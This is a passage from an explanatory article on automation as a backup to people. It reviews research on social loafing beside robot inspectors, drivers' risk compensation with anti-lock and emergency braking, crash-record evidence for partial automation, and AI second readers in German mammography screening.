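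With only 11 and 8 radiologists in the two groups, a few unusually stubborn ones could account for some of the results. Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues. When people had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, one experiment found that they made slightly better predictions, another found that they relied less on wrong advice, and a third found no difference.

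### Knowing that a robot has already checked

In both workflows, the radiologists knew that they were responsible for the diagnosis. An inspector on a production line may know that someone or something else has already examined the part. People often put less effort into a task when they share it than when they do it alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this also happens when the teammate is a robot.

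Participants searched circuit boards for manufacturing defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had already inspected. Gizmodo reported that people found fewer defects when told that a competent robot had already reviewed the board. Both groups did the same job and had to search actively, so the boredom of passive monitoring is unlikely to explain the difference.

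It is less clear whether they cared less or reasonably guessed where their effort would do the most good. If a competent robot has already removed most of the defects, a long search finds fewer. The two explanations would call for different remedies in a factory. Managers could make a loafing inspector individually responsible for the result, but an inspector who has judged the odds correctly needs a reason to search for the few defects that remain.

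Cymek and colleagues compared inspecting after a robot with inspecting alone, but did not test the reverse order. Someone who inspects a board first, knowing that a robot will check it afterwards, could slack off for the same reason. Adding a third group that inspects before the robot would test whether the order matters or only the fact that the inspector is not the sole check. If the loss were equally large in both orders, putting the person first would not protect their effort on a task like this. The case for automation as backup would then have to rest on tasks such as driving, where the work stops or goes wrong as soon as the person neglects it.

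The effect may have been weaker in the laboratory because participants knew the researchers were watching them. They were also told they were in a team with the robot and shown its work, but they never worked with it directly. Cymek told Robohub that measuring the size of the problem would require tests in real workplaces, with skilled workers who routinely share tasks with robots.

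## Whether drivers take more risks when a system protects them

A driver who trusts a car's protection may decide to drive faster or closer to the vehicle in front. Researchers call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective system has made the activity safer. It differs from complacency, in which the driver checks less carefully. A driver who compensates may leave a shorter gap but still watch the brake lights ahead closely, while a complacent driver may keep the usual gap and look at a phone.

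Drivers can become complacent without taking more risk in other ways. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes an experiment by Stanton and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap behind slower vehicles. They found no difference in speed or following distance with and without the system. But when the system failed, 4 of the 12 drivers hit the car in front.

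In the break-even condition, risk compensation raises the number of hazards a driver meets and complacency raises the share the driver misses, so the two effects multiply. If emergency braking fails to catch half of the hazards the driver misses, its benefit is canceled when either figure doubles or when both rise by about 41 percent, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2.

Risk compensation can also raise the system's miss rate, because a car that goes faster or follows more closely has less room to stop. If that rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, an increase of only two-thirds in the hazards that drivers miss would cancel the system's benefit. The condition is also based on the number of missed hazards rather than the harm they do, so it leaves out the greater force of a faster collision.

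### Peltzman and the price of speed

In the 1960s, US safety rules began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman examined accident data from 1947 to 1972. He used the years before regulation to project what the death rate would have been without the rules, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. The actual death rate was no lower than his projection. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying he was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents causing only property damage had increased.

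Peltzman explained this as a trade-off between risk and the benefits of speed. Driving fast saves time and may be exciting, but it raises the driver's chance of death. A seat belt lowers that chance at any given speed, so drivers tend to go faster, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Suppose a belt would cut a driver's yearly chance of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 if nothing else changed. If the driver speeds up and the chance settles at 1.5 in 10,000, half of the expected gain is lost, but the driver is still safer than before and arrives sooner. Pedestrians, however, face faster cars and get no protection from the belt.

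The theory does not predict how much of the safety gain drivers will give up, so the argument depends on the data. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. But he inferred this from death rates and did not observe how anyone drove. If he underestimated how many people would have died without the rules, rules that saved lives would appear to have had no effect.

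Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several researchers had found that seat belts and the federal standards greatly reduced occupant deaths. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, analyzed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After allowing for vehicle type and age, he linked the standards to far fewer occupant deaths per mile. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists, the opposite of the shift Peltzman reported. Some of the rules, such as the one on dual brakes, may have helped drivers avoid collisions.

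Vrolix describes a study by Crandall and Graham that found partial compensation. They extended the data to 1981 and allowed for more factors, including car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

Evans and Graham found a similar result for seat-belt laws in the 50 US states. The laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7 percent and cyclist deaths by 14.3 percent. Car occupants account for many more deaths than those two groups, so these increases would not have cancelled an 8 percent fall. The increases still matter for fairness, because the belts did not protect the people who bore the extra risk.

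### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, arguing that people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept and adjust their behavior until the two match, much as a thermostat regulates temperature. If better brakes make driving feel safer than the target, drivers speed up or pay less attention until the perceived risk rises back to it. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), Wilde concluded that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk. Safety equipment would then have no lasting effect on accident rates unless it changed the target, so he recommended measures such as rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

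His supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then accident rates returned to their earlier levels over about a year. Drivers probably took more care while the roads felt dangerous. But we would expect people to drive cautiously in an unfamiliar situation and relax as they got used to it, whether or not they had a fixed target. The switch also made driving seem more dangerous only temporarily, which is quite different from a permanent improvement in equipment.

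Vrolix reports several objections to the theory. Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their targets or how researchers could measure them. A supporter can therefore attribute any lasting fall in accidents to a lower target, which makes the theory very hard to disprove. Wilde also stated the theory for whole populations, and it is not clear how it applies to an individual. Most drivers go for years without a serious crash, so they would struggle to notice if their chance of one halved. Evans and Graham rejected full compensation because seat-belt laws had saved about as many car occupants as engineers had predicted.

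The theory raises a fair question about how to measure a safety gain. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless debate whether making one place safer leads to more accidents elsewhere. If it does, a study of only the improved place would exaggerate the benefit.

### When drivers are likely to compensate

Partial compensation leaves open which systems people will compensate for. In a lecture in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund described the hypothesis as the idea that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. He set out four conditions, and considered compensation unlikely if any of them is missing:

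- **The person notices the protection.** Drivers can feel better brakes or studded tyres at once, but they may not know that engineers have strengthened a door.
- **The protection affects the person.** It may make the task easier or more comfortable, or make the person feel safer.
- **The person has a motive to use it up.** A driver who is late gains from going faster, while someone on a relaxed trip may not.
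- **The person is free to do so.** Drivers have a lot of freedom because police rarely enforce traffic laws strictly.

These conditions are rules of thumb and don't predict how large the effect will be. Some experiments support the idea that noticing the protection matters. Grant and Smiley tested 81 Canadian drivers and found that those who had experienced the extra control of anti-lock brakes drove faster through a curve than those who had not. In Streff and Geller's go-cart experiment, people who first drove without a seat belt drove faster after putting one on.

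An airbag does not change how a car drives, so Hedlund's conditions suggest that drivers will compensate little for it. Vrolix reports mixed results. Peterson and colleagues compared insurance claims for car models before and after they gained airbags. Injury claims rose relative to other models in two of the four yearly comparisons, and the other two showed no effect. The increases do not establish that drivers took more risks, because claims do not show how people drove.

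### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes are a narrow kind of automated backup that corrects one driving error, braking so hard that the wheels lock and the driver can no longer steer. Drivers can feel them working and can use the extra control to drive faster or brake later. Gibson and Crooks foresaw this problem in 1938. They wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn their new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin.

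A small increase in speed can cancel the benefit of better brakes. Braking distance is proportional to the square of a car's speed, so driving about 5 percent faster offsets a 10 percent reduction in braking distance. The distance covered before the driver reacts also grows with speed, and better brakes don't shorten it. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a test-track study in which drivers practised with anti-lock brakes on wet surfaces and then chose their own speed. They drove slightly faster and needed as much distance to stop in an emergency as with standard brakes.

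Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested whether this happens in ordinary traffic. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they describe randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to taxis that were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes, which made the comparison unusually fair. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, when few cars had the brakes, and data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

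According to Vrolix, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, although the difference could be due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply and held their lane less accurately. They also got into more traffic conflicts, in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. A further analysis of one year's accidents found no difference in overall rate or severity, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

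The behaviour of the Munich drivers is better evidence for compensation than the accident rates are. One German engineer, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, forecast that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10 to 15 percent of accidents with injuries or heavy damage. A study would need roughly 650 to 1,500 accidents among the taxis without the brakes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction that small. A smaller study could easily find no reliable difference even if the brakes worked as he forecast. The drivers also knew which brakes they had, and because they drove for a living, they had more practice with the brakes than most people and perhaps more reason to hurry.

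Besides choosing more risk, the drivers paid less attention because they felt safer. This was one of six ways of compensating that Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified. In terms of the break-even condition, less attention raises the share of hazards drivers miss, while higher speeds raise the number they meet. Both can come from the same feeling of safety, so a study that measures only speed may underestimate the total effect.

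In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on their way to the airport and matched the recordings with questionnaires the drivers answered on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. At 60 km/h, that is a difference of 10 metres. The researchers found no difference in speed, but dense traffic may have kept drivers from going as fast as they liked. Taxis with airbags did not follow more closely or drive faster than those without. This fits Hedlund's conditions, since drivers can feel anti-lock brakes but not an airbag.

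Sagberg and colleagues did not assign the taxis at random, so drivers who preferred short gaps may have been more likely to have newer cars with anti-lock brakes. The researchers could adjust only for differences that the questionnaires covered. They also measured only driving behaviour on one route, not accidents, so the study cannot show whether the closer following did any harm. A gap of 2.2 seconds may be safe enough for an attentive driver.

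Vrolix describes a study by Evans and Gerrish of accident records from ordinary cars. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car in front, but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The risk of being hit from behind could rise without any change in how people drive, because a car that stops quickly is harder for a following car with ordinary brakes to avoid. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely to hit a moving car in front, which suggests that their drivers were following more closely or going faster.

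Farmer and colleagues found that cars with anti-lock brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but in more crashes that killed their own occupants. This is the reverse of Peltzman's pattern. The increase was especially large for cars that rolled over or ran off the road. Drivers may have taken more risks, or they may have steered sharply while braking hard, which locked wheels would have prevented.

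Some drivers may also have failed to use the brakes properly. The British transport research organisation TRL found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. It suggested that younger men might be better able to press the pedal hard enough. A disappointing accident rate can come from poor design or lack of practice, as well as from drivers taking more risks.

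### Six weeks with crash warnings

The University of Michigan tested crash warnings on 108 volunteers, who each used an equipped Honda Accord as their own car for 40 days. The warnings were off for the first 12 days and on for the remaining 28. They alerted drivers to a likely collision with the vehicle ahead, drifting out of the lane, changing lanes towards another vehicle, and entering a curve too fast. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report* (Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues, 2010) compares how each person drove in the two periods, over a total of 213,309 miles.

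| | Warnings off | Warnings on | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per 100 miles | 14.6 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Average length of a lane departure | 1.98 s | 1.66 s | Yes |
| Share of following time at a gap of 1 second or less | 21% | 24% | Yes |
| Hard braking per 100 miles | 4.45 | 5.01 | No |
| Video clips with a secondary task | 40.9% | 42.0% | No |

Lane keeping improved the most. Drivers also signalled more often before changing lanes, because changing without a signal set off a warning. Drivers learned to avoid the situations that triggered warnings, so a backup can reduce how many hazards they meet. Peltzman and Wilde concentrated on the opposite effect, but a warning system gives drivers feedback on small errors, which a seat belt or an airbag cannot.

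The shorter following gaps look like risk compensation, though the change was small. Drivers in their twenties spent 31 percent of their following time at a gap of one second or less, compared with 14 percent for drivers in their sixties, a difference more than five times as large as the one between driving with and without warnings. If dangerous moments behind other vehicles rose in proportion to the time spent at short gaps, they would have increased by a seventh. The warnings would then have had to prevent only an eighth of the resulting crashes to offset that increase, provided that drivers were no less attentive.

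The increase may have come from drivers getting used to an unfamiliar car rather than from the warnings. Everyone drove first without warnings and then with them, and no group went without them for the full 40 days. The statistical evidence was also not strong (p = 0.039), and Sayer and colleagues tested many outcomes, so one or two might cross the usual threshold by chance. They call the result unexpected because an earlier field test of forward warnings had found slightly fewer short gaps in some conditions.

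The researchers checked 2,160 five-second video clips, ten per driver from each period, for secondary tasks such as eating, using a phone and talking to a passenger. They found a small increase that could be due to chance, and Sayer and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of drivers relying too much on the system. But if the clips are treated as independent, the data are still consistent with a real increase of up to about 5 percentage points. The clips also left out the five seconds before and after any warning, when inattention might have been easiest to see. And a count of visible activities would not detect drivers who stopped watching for hazards without taking up another task.

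Sayer, LeBlanc and colleagues (2011) wrote in their summary of the results, *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Field Operational Test Final Program Report*, that they had observed no negative behavioural adaptation. The fuller report had described the results more accurately, applying this finding only to secondary tasks and recommending further study of the shorter gaps.

In interviews afterwards, more than 60 percent of the drivers said they did not rely on the system. Of those who said they did, three-quarters said they relied on its blind-spot display when changing lanes. One driver recalled texting with both hands off the wheel when the car ahead braked, and said the warning gave him time to stop. The system worked as a backup in that case, but his account doesn't show whether he would have been texting if the car hadn't had the system.

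### Applying the conditions to emergency braking

Hedlund's conditions suggest that people will compensate less for emergency braking than for anti-lock brakes. A driver can feel anti-lock brakes work by braking hard on a wet road, and can learn how much later to brake. Emergency braking makes no difference to an ordinary trip, and a careful driver may rarely or never set it off. Drivers have much the same motive and freedom to compensate with either system, since they can save time by speeding or use a phone when bored.

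Drivers may still notice emergency braking because of the warnings that often come with it. In the Michigan test, drivers heard a forward collision warning about once every 250 miles, and just over half of these warnings were invalid. Frequent warnings remind drivers that they have a backup, but invalid ones may also teach them not to trust it. Drivers can also learn about the system from a salesperson or an advertisement before it has ever acted, which could make them feel protected before they have experienced its limits. Knowing about the backup made little difference to the students in Cabrall and colleagues' simulator, but their drives were too short for them to come to depend on it.

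The danger is greatest when drivers feel safer than they are. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which safety improves when protection increases by more than the feeling of being protected, and declines when the reverse happens. A driver who assumes that emergency braking works equally well at any speed and in any weather could take risks that the system can't protect against. The taxi drivers in Munich also overestimated their safety under some conditions, even though they could try out their brakes every day.

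These predictions still need a direct test. Drivers in the taxi studies had to press the brakes themselves, and the Michigan cars only warned drivers, apart from a brief brake pulse with forward warnings. Crash rates can test the predictions even without records of how people drive, because they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers take. But the comparison has to cover every type of crash. A study of anti-lock brakes that counted only collisions with the car in front on wet roads would have found a large benefit and missed the extra cars that ran off the road.

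## Crash rates and driver attention on public roads

Electronic stability control is an older automated backup than emergency braking. When a car starts to slide away from where the driver is steering, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back. On most trips it does not intervene. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that it saved close to 4,000 lives from 2008 to 2012, including 1,144 in 2012 (446 in passenger cars and 698 in light trucks and vans).

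Nobody can count the people who would have died without a system, so researchers estimate lives saved from the deaths that did occur. If a system prevents half of the deaths in some type of crash, each death in an equipped car implies that one other person survived. If it prevents only a third, it takes two deaths to imply one survivor. The estimate depends heavily on the system's assumed effectiveness and can change later. In *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, estimated that the system saved 1,225 lives in 2012 and 1,949 in 2015. Much of the increase probably came from the growing number of cars with the system.

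### Emergency braking in crash records

The largest estimates for automatic emergency braking come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, nine carmakers with about 80 percent of the US market supplied equipment records for some 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched these records with police crash reports from 16 states, which left more than 2.1 million vehicles whose crashes were relevant to the systems under study.

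MITRE (2025) summarises the main results, and MITRE later announced a separate one for crashes that caused injuries:

| Type of crash | Model years | Reduction with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 2015–2023 | 49% |
| Front-to-rear | 2015–2017 | 46% |
| Front-to-rear | 2021–2023 | 52% |
| Rear-end with injuries | 2021–2023 | nearly 60% |
| Single vehicle hitting a pedestrian or other non-motorist head-on | 2015–2023 | 9% |

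The larger effect on injuries makes sense, because a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits more slowly. CollisionWeek (2026) reported a similar figure from a University of Michigan and General Motors study of records from about 12 million GM vehicles, which linked emergency braking to 57 percent fewer injury crashes. That figure presumably covers only the types of crash that the system can affect, since forward emergency braking could not prevent half of all injuries on the road.

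The result for pedestrians is much weaker, and far below what Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash suggests. The figure covers many older systems and a wide range of conditions. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models also found that they had trouble consistently avoiding pedestrians in low light, when drivers have trouble seeing them too. Drivers and these systems therefore probably tend to miss the same pedestrians.

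These figures measure the driver and the system together. If drivers with emergency braking drive exactly as they would without it, a 49 percent reduction means that the system fails to prevent 51 percent of the front-to-rear crashes they would otherwise have had. But if having the system led drivers to miss 20 percent more hazards, the same reduction would require a system that failed in only about 42 percent of cases. Crash rates depend on the product of how often drivers miss hazards and how often the system fails, so they can't separate the two. The product is what matters to someone deciding whether to buy the system, but it doesn't show whether drivers stay as attentive when automation is their backup. It shows only that any loss of attention has been too small to cancel the benefit in these crashes.

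### Cars that differ in more than their brakes

The simplest way to estimate the effect of a system is to compare crashes per mile in cars with and without it. Researchers often don't know the mileage, but they can measure how much each group of cars is on the road by counting a type of crash that the system should not affect, such as being hit from behind. If equipped and unequipped cars are each hit from behind 1,000 times, but the unequipped cars hit the car in front 1,000 times and the equipped cars do so 500 times, the system appears to halve the crashes it is meant to prevent.

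The method fails if the system also changes how often the second type of crash happens. If equipped cars were hit from behind 10 percent more often because they brake suddenly, the researchers would count 1,100 such crashes and conclude that equipped cars had been on the road 10 percent more. The apparent reduction would be 55 percent instead of 50, so a harmful side effect would make the system look better. Using actual mileage avoids this problem. In 2025, PARTS added mileage for individual cars in two vehicle segments, taken from the cars' data connections and dealers' records.

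Adjusting for mileage does not remove other differences between drivers. People who pay for a safety package may be more cautious than those who buy the basic model, and they may drive on different roads or at different times. Newer cars also differ from older ones in many ways besides their brakes. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as a driver's age, but police reports contain little information about how careful a driver usually is.

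Equipment records also list only the systems a car had when it left the factory, so they don't show whether the owner later switched one off. If some owners did, the studies understate the system's effect when it is on. This is probably a small problem for emergency braking, because most drivers who have it leave it on, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research organisation that insurers fund.

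The reductions are smaller when a broader range of crashes is counted. The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied insurance claims for the Nissan Rogue, a small sport utility vehicle. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 percent lower for Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and emergency braking. In police records, vehicles with the same combination had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017 with both systems had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to others and 7 percent fewer for damage to the insured car.

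The insurance figures are smaller because they include scrapes in car parks and other collisions that emergency braking does little to prevent. They are still a useful check on risk compensation, because total claims would not have fallen if drivers had offset all of their extra protection by driving worse elsewhere. Claims did fall, but by too little to rule out that drivers offset some of the benefit.

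### Braking for nothing

Emergency braking systems sometimes brake when the road is clear. In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. The trucking publication Land Line reported in *NHTSA* that in some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane, and that the investigation was still active in late 2026. Other truck drivers told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend had set off their brakes.

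Eighteen complaints are not enough to calculate a rate, because most drivers whose truck brakes for a shadow and then continues probably never tell the government, and the number of miles these trucks drove is missing. Complaints about trucks also don't show how often cars do the same. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, and how it stops depends on its cargo.

Even a very low rate of false activations could matter, because crashes are so rare. NHTSA counts nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019. If Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, that is about one crash every 1.4 million miles. A system that prevented 49 percent of them would prevent one about every 2.8 million miles. If it also braked hard for no reason once every 100,000 miles, it would do so about 28 times for each crash it prevented. The system could still do more good than harm, since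 most of those events would only startle the driver, but not if the average false activation did more than a twenty-eighth of the harm of a rear-end crash.

Many of the studies that credit emergency braking with preventing crashes would miss this harm. If a car brakes for a shadow and is hit from behind, the crash isn't included in counts of how often equipped cars hit the car in front, and it usually doesn't lead to a claim against the braking driver's liability insurance. A study that uses how often cars are hit from behind to estimate how much they are driven is even more misleading, because it treats the crash as evidence of extra driving.

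### The US rule in late 2026

Nearly every new car in the United States already has automatic emergency braking, though no federal rule requiring it is in force yet. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles, and by 2026 they had done so for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). To qualify, a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, though many current systems do much better.

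NHTSA adopted a far stricter standard in May 2024. It requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and to brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

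The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued in January 2025, arguing that the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its president, John Bozzella, says that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers.

Stopping distances partly support this complaint. With hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 43 metres from 62 mph. To avoid a stationary car, the system has to start braking at least 0.6 seconds before impact at the lower speed and nearly 1.6 seconds before at the higher one. At the higher speed, an attentive driver may still be about to brake or change lanes when the system has to act, so it has to overrule some drivers who would have avoided the crash themselves. Designers could limit the requirement's side effects with better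 sensors and predictions, but how far they can do so by the deadline is disputed.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal, although the headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown trouble at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*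 (2026).

The delay would postpone the date by which emergency braking systems have to work at motorway speeds and after dark, the conditions in which the evidence for them is weakest. New cars would still have emergency braking in the meantime.

### Partial automation in crash records

There is much less evidence that partial automation reduces crashes. HLDI found that the Rogue's system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce insurance claims any more than emergency braking did. It found no reliable additional benefit from BMW's system either.

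Claims data could hide a real benefit, because drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways and many claims come from slow collisions in town. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore went to police records from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. She looked only at front-to-rear and lane-departure crashes, the ones that partial automation might prevent, and separated motorways from other roads. At first the results for the Rogue looked promising:

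| Equipment | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

An increase in the crash reduction from 54 to 62 percent would mean that lane centring removed about a sixth of the remaining crashes. Lane-departure crashes were 44 percent lower for Rogues with both ProPILOT Assist and lane-departure prevention.

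But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads as on fast ones. Drivers have little use for the system on slow roads, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle, so something else about these cars or their owners must have lowered the crash rate. The differences were greatest in the dark, which suggested that the headlights were responsible. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, and earlier IIHS research had found that headlights of that standard reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent.

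For the BMWs, she could compare only lane-departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing frontal collisions. Partial automation made no reliable difference on any type of road. IIHS president David Harkey calls it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

The same doubt applies to emergency braking, since buyers may get it in a package with better headlights and other improvements. Cicchino's comparison shows how to test for this. A system that works should reduce the crashes it is designed to prevent, and do so on the roads where people use it. Emergency braking does well on the first part of this test, with a large fall in front-to-rear crashes across many makes of car. Differences between drivers could explain part of that fall, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

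The evidence on partial automation doesn't show that it is dangerous. Neither the insurers nor the police knew whether the system was on during a crash, and most drivers turn it on only occasionally. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles, halving their crash rate while it was on would lower their overall rate by only about 5 percent, and doubling it would raise the overall rate by about 10 percent. Differences between owners could easily hide either effect. Restricting the comparison to motorways helps, though drivers may leave the system off there too. The cars are also between five and eleven years old, and newer systems may do better.

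Emergency braking also complicates the comparison. These cars had it along with partial automation, so when the driver failed to correct the car's steering or speed, another automated system could still brake. A similar crash rate for the two groups could mean that drivers supervise well, or that they supervise poorly and emergency braking prevents some of the resulting crashes.

IIHS reports more favorable results for one component, adaptive cruise control, which it associates with longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes. Systems that warn drivers about leaving the lane or help them stay in it have a mixed record. The Michigan study linked lane keep assist to 14 percent fewer injury crashes, while Cicchino found no reliable effect from lane-departure prevention alone.

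### Attention and crashes in the same study

The theory behind both arrangements is about attention, but crash records contain very little information about it, and equipment records contain none. A police report may mention a phone, but it cannot show how often the driver looked away during the hundreds of uneventful trips before the crash. IIHS warns that partial automation can cause boredom and a false sense of security. The simulator experiments support that concern, because supervisors looked away far more than drivers did, but IIHS's crash data neither confirm nor refute it.

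Researchers need cameras in the car to record drivers' attention on the road, which limits how many people they can follow. The University of Michigan's test of crash warnings covered about 213,000 miles. At the national rate of one rear-end crash in 1.4 million miles, the test would have had to be more than six times as long before one of its drivers was likely to cause one.

Researchers would need about 50 rear-end crashes without the system and 25 with it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a halving of the crash rate. Collecting that many would take nearly 70 million miles in each condition, more than 300 times the length of the Michigan test. A study of partial automation would need more miles, because its effect is probably smaller and only the miles with the system on would count.

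Researchers can learn more from a small study by recording the moments when a driver has to correct the car, which are much more common than crashes. But good results from such a study can be too reassuring. If drivers supervising partial automation were filmed facing 1,000 problems and responded in time to every one, their true miss rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a driver whose car needed correcting twice a week would miss a problem about once every three years, which is far too often if the misses lead to serious crashes.

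The problems in the sample would also be mostly familiar ones, such as faded lane markings that cause errors at the same place every morning. A driver who handles those well may be ready for them because they recur. The research on rare targets suggests that the same driver would do worse on a failure the car had never produced before. Attention may also change over months, as drivers learn how seldom they have to act. To detect such a change, researchers have to record the same people from their first drives with the system and compare them with people who get used to a new car without it.

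Some of the data needed to link crash rates to driver attention may already exist. Many cars with partial automation monitor the driver's eyes or hands and warn drivers who seem inattentive, a kind of safeguard Cicchino considers essential. If carmakers kept records of this monitoring, researchers could match them with crash reports, as PARTS does with data on vehicle equipment, and could also learn whether the automation was on. But PARTS decides by consensus, so each carmaker would have to agree to share records that might show its customers looking away from the road.

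## Medical trials of AI as second reader and as first reader

Hospitals often record what a doctor concluded, what the software concluded and what illness the patient turned out to have. Crash records rarely contain comparable information. Medical studies can therefore show who looked first, who could overrule whom and which errors got through. But most count errors or cancers found, and few follow patients long enough to show whether they were better off.

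### One product in both roles

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either sees something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each scan, the radiologists chose between their ordinary viewing software and a viewer with AI. The AI group was the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read in the AI viewer.

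That viewer combined both arrangements. It tagged the least suspicious scans, 59 percent of those in the AI group, as normal before a radiologist opened them. The radiologist still read them and could disagree, so the human was the backup. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, the AI was the backup. The viewer showed no AI result until the radiologist had judged the scan. If the radiologist called it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

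| | Alert after the reading | Normal tag before the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked first | Radiologist | AI |
| Scans | 2,233 alerts shown | 154,891 tagged |
| Where radiologists disagreed with the first judgment | 1,077 alerts accepted | 8,032 sent to a consensus conference |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

(All figures are for the AI group.)

The 204 cancers found after an alert were 12 percent of all the cancers in the AI group. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with only about six in a thousand women in the programme overall. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim may be slightly too strong, because one suspicious reading is enough for a consensus conference, and the second radiologist could have flagged some of them.

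Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those pointed to a real cancer. If many did, the backup's weak point was radiologists rejecting correct alerts rather than the software's detection.

The AI missed the 20 cancers in the right-hand column, and people caught them. This count isn't enough to calculate how often radiologists miss cancers when they back up the AI, because that also requires the number of cancers that both the AI and the radiologists passed as normal. Those cancers will also appear only in the follow-up.

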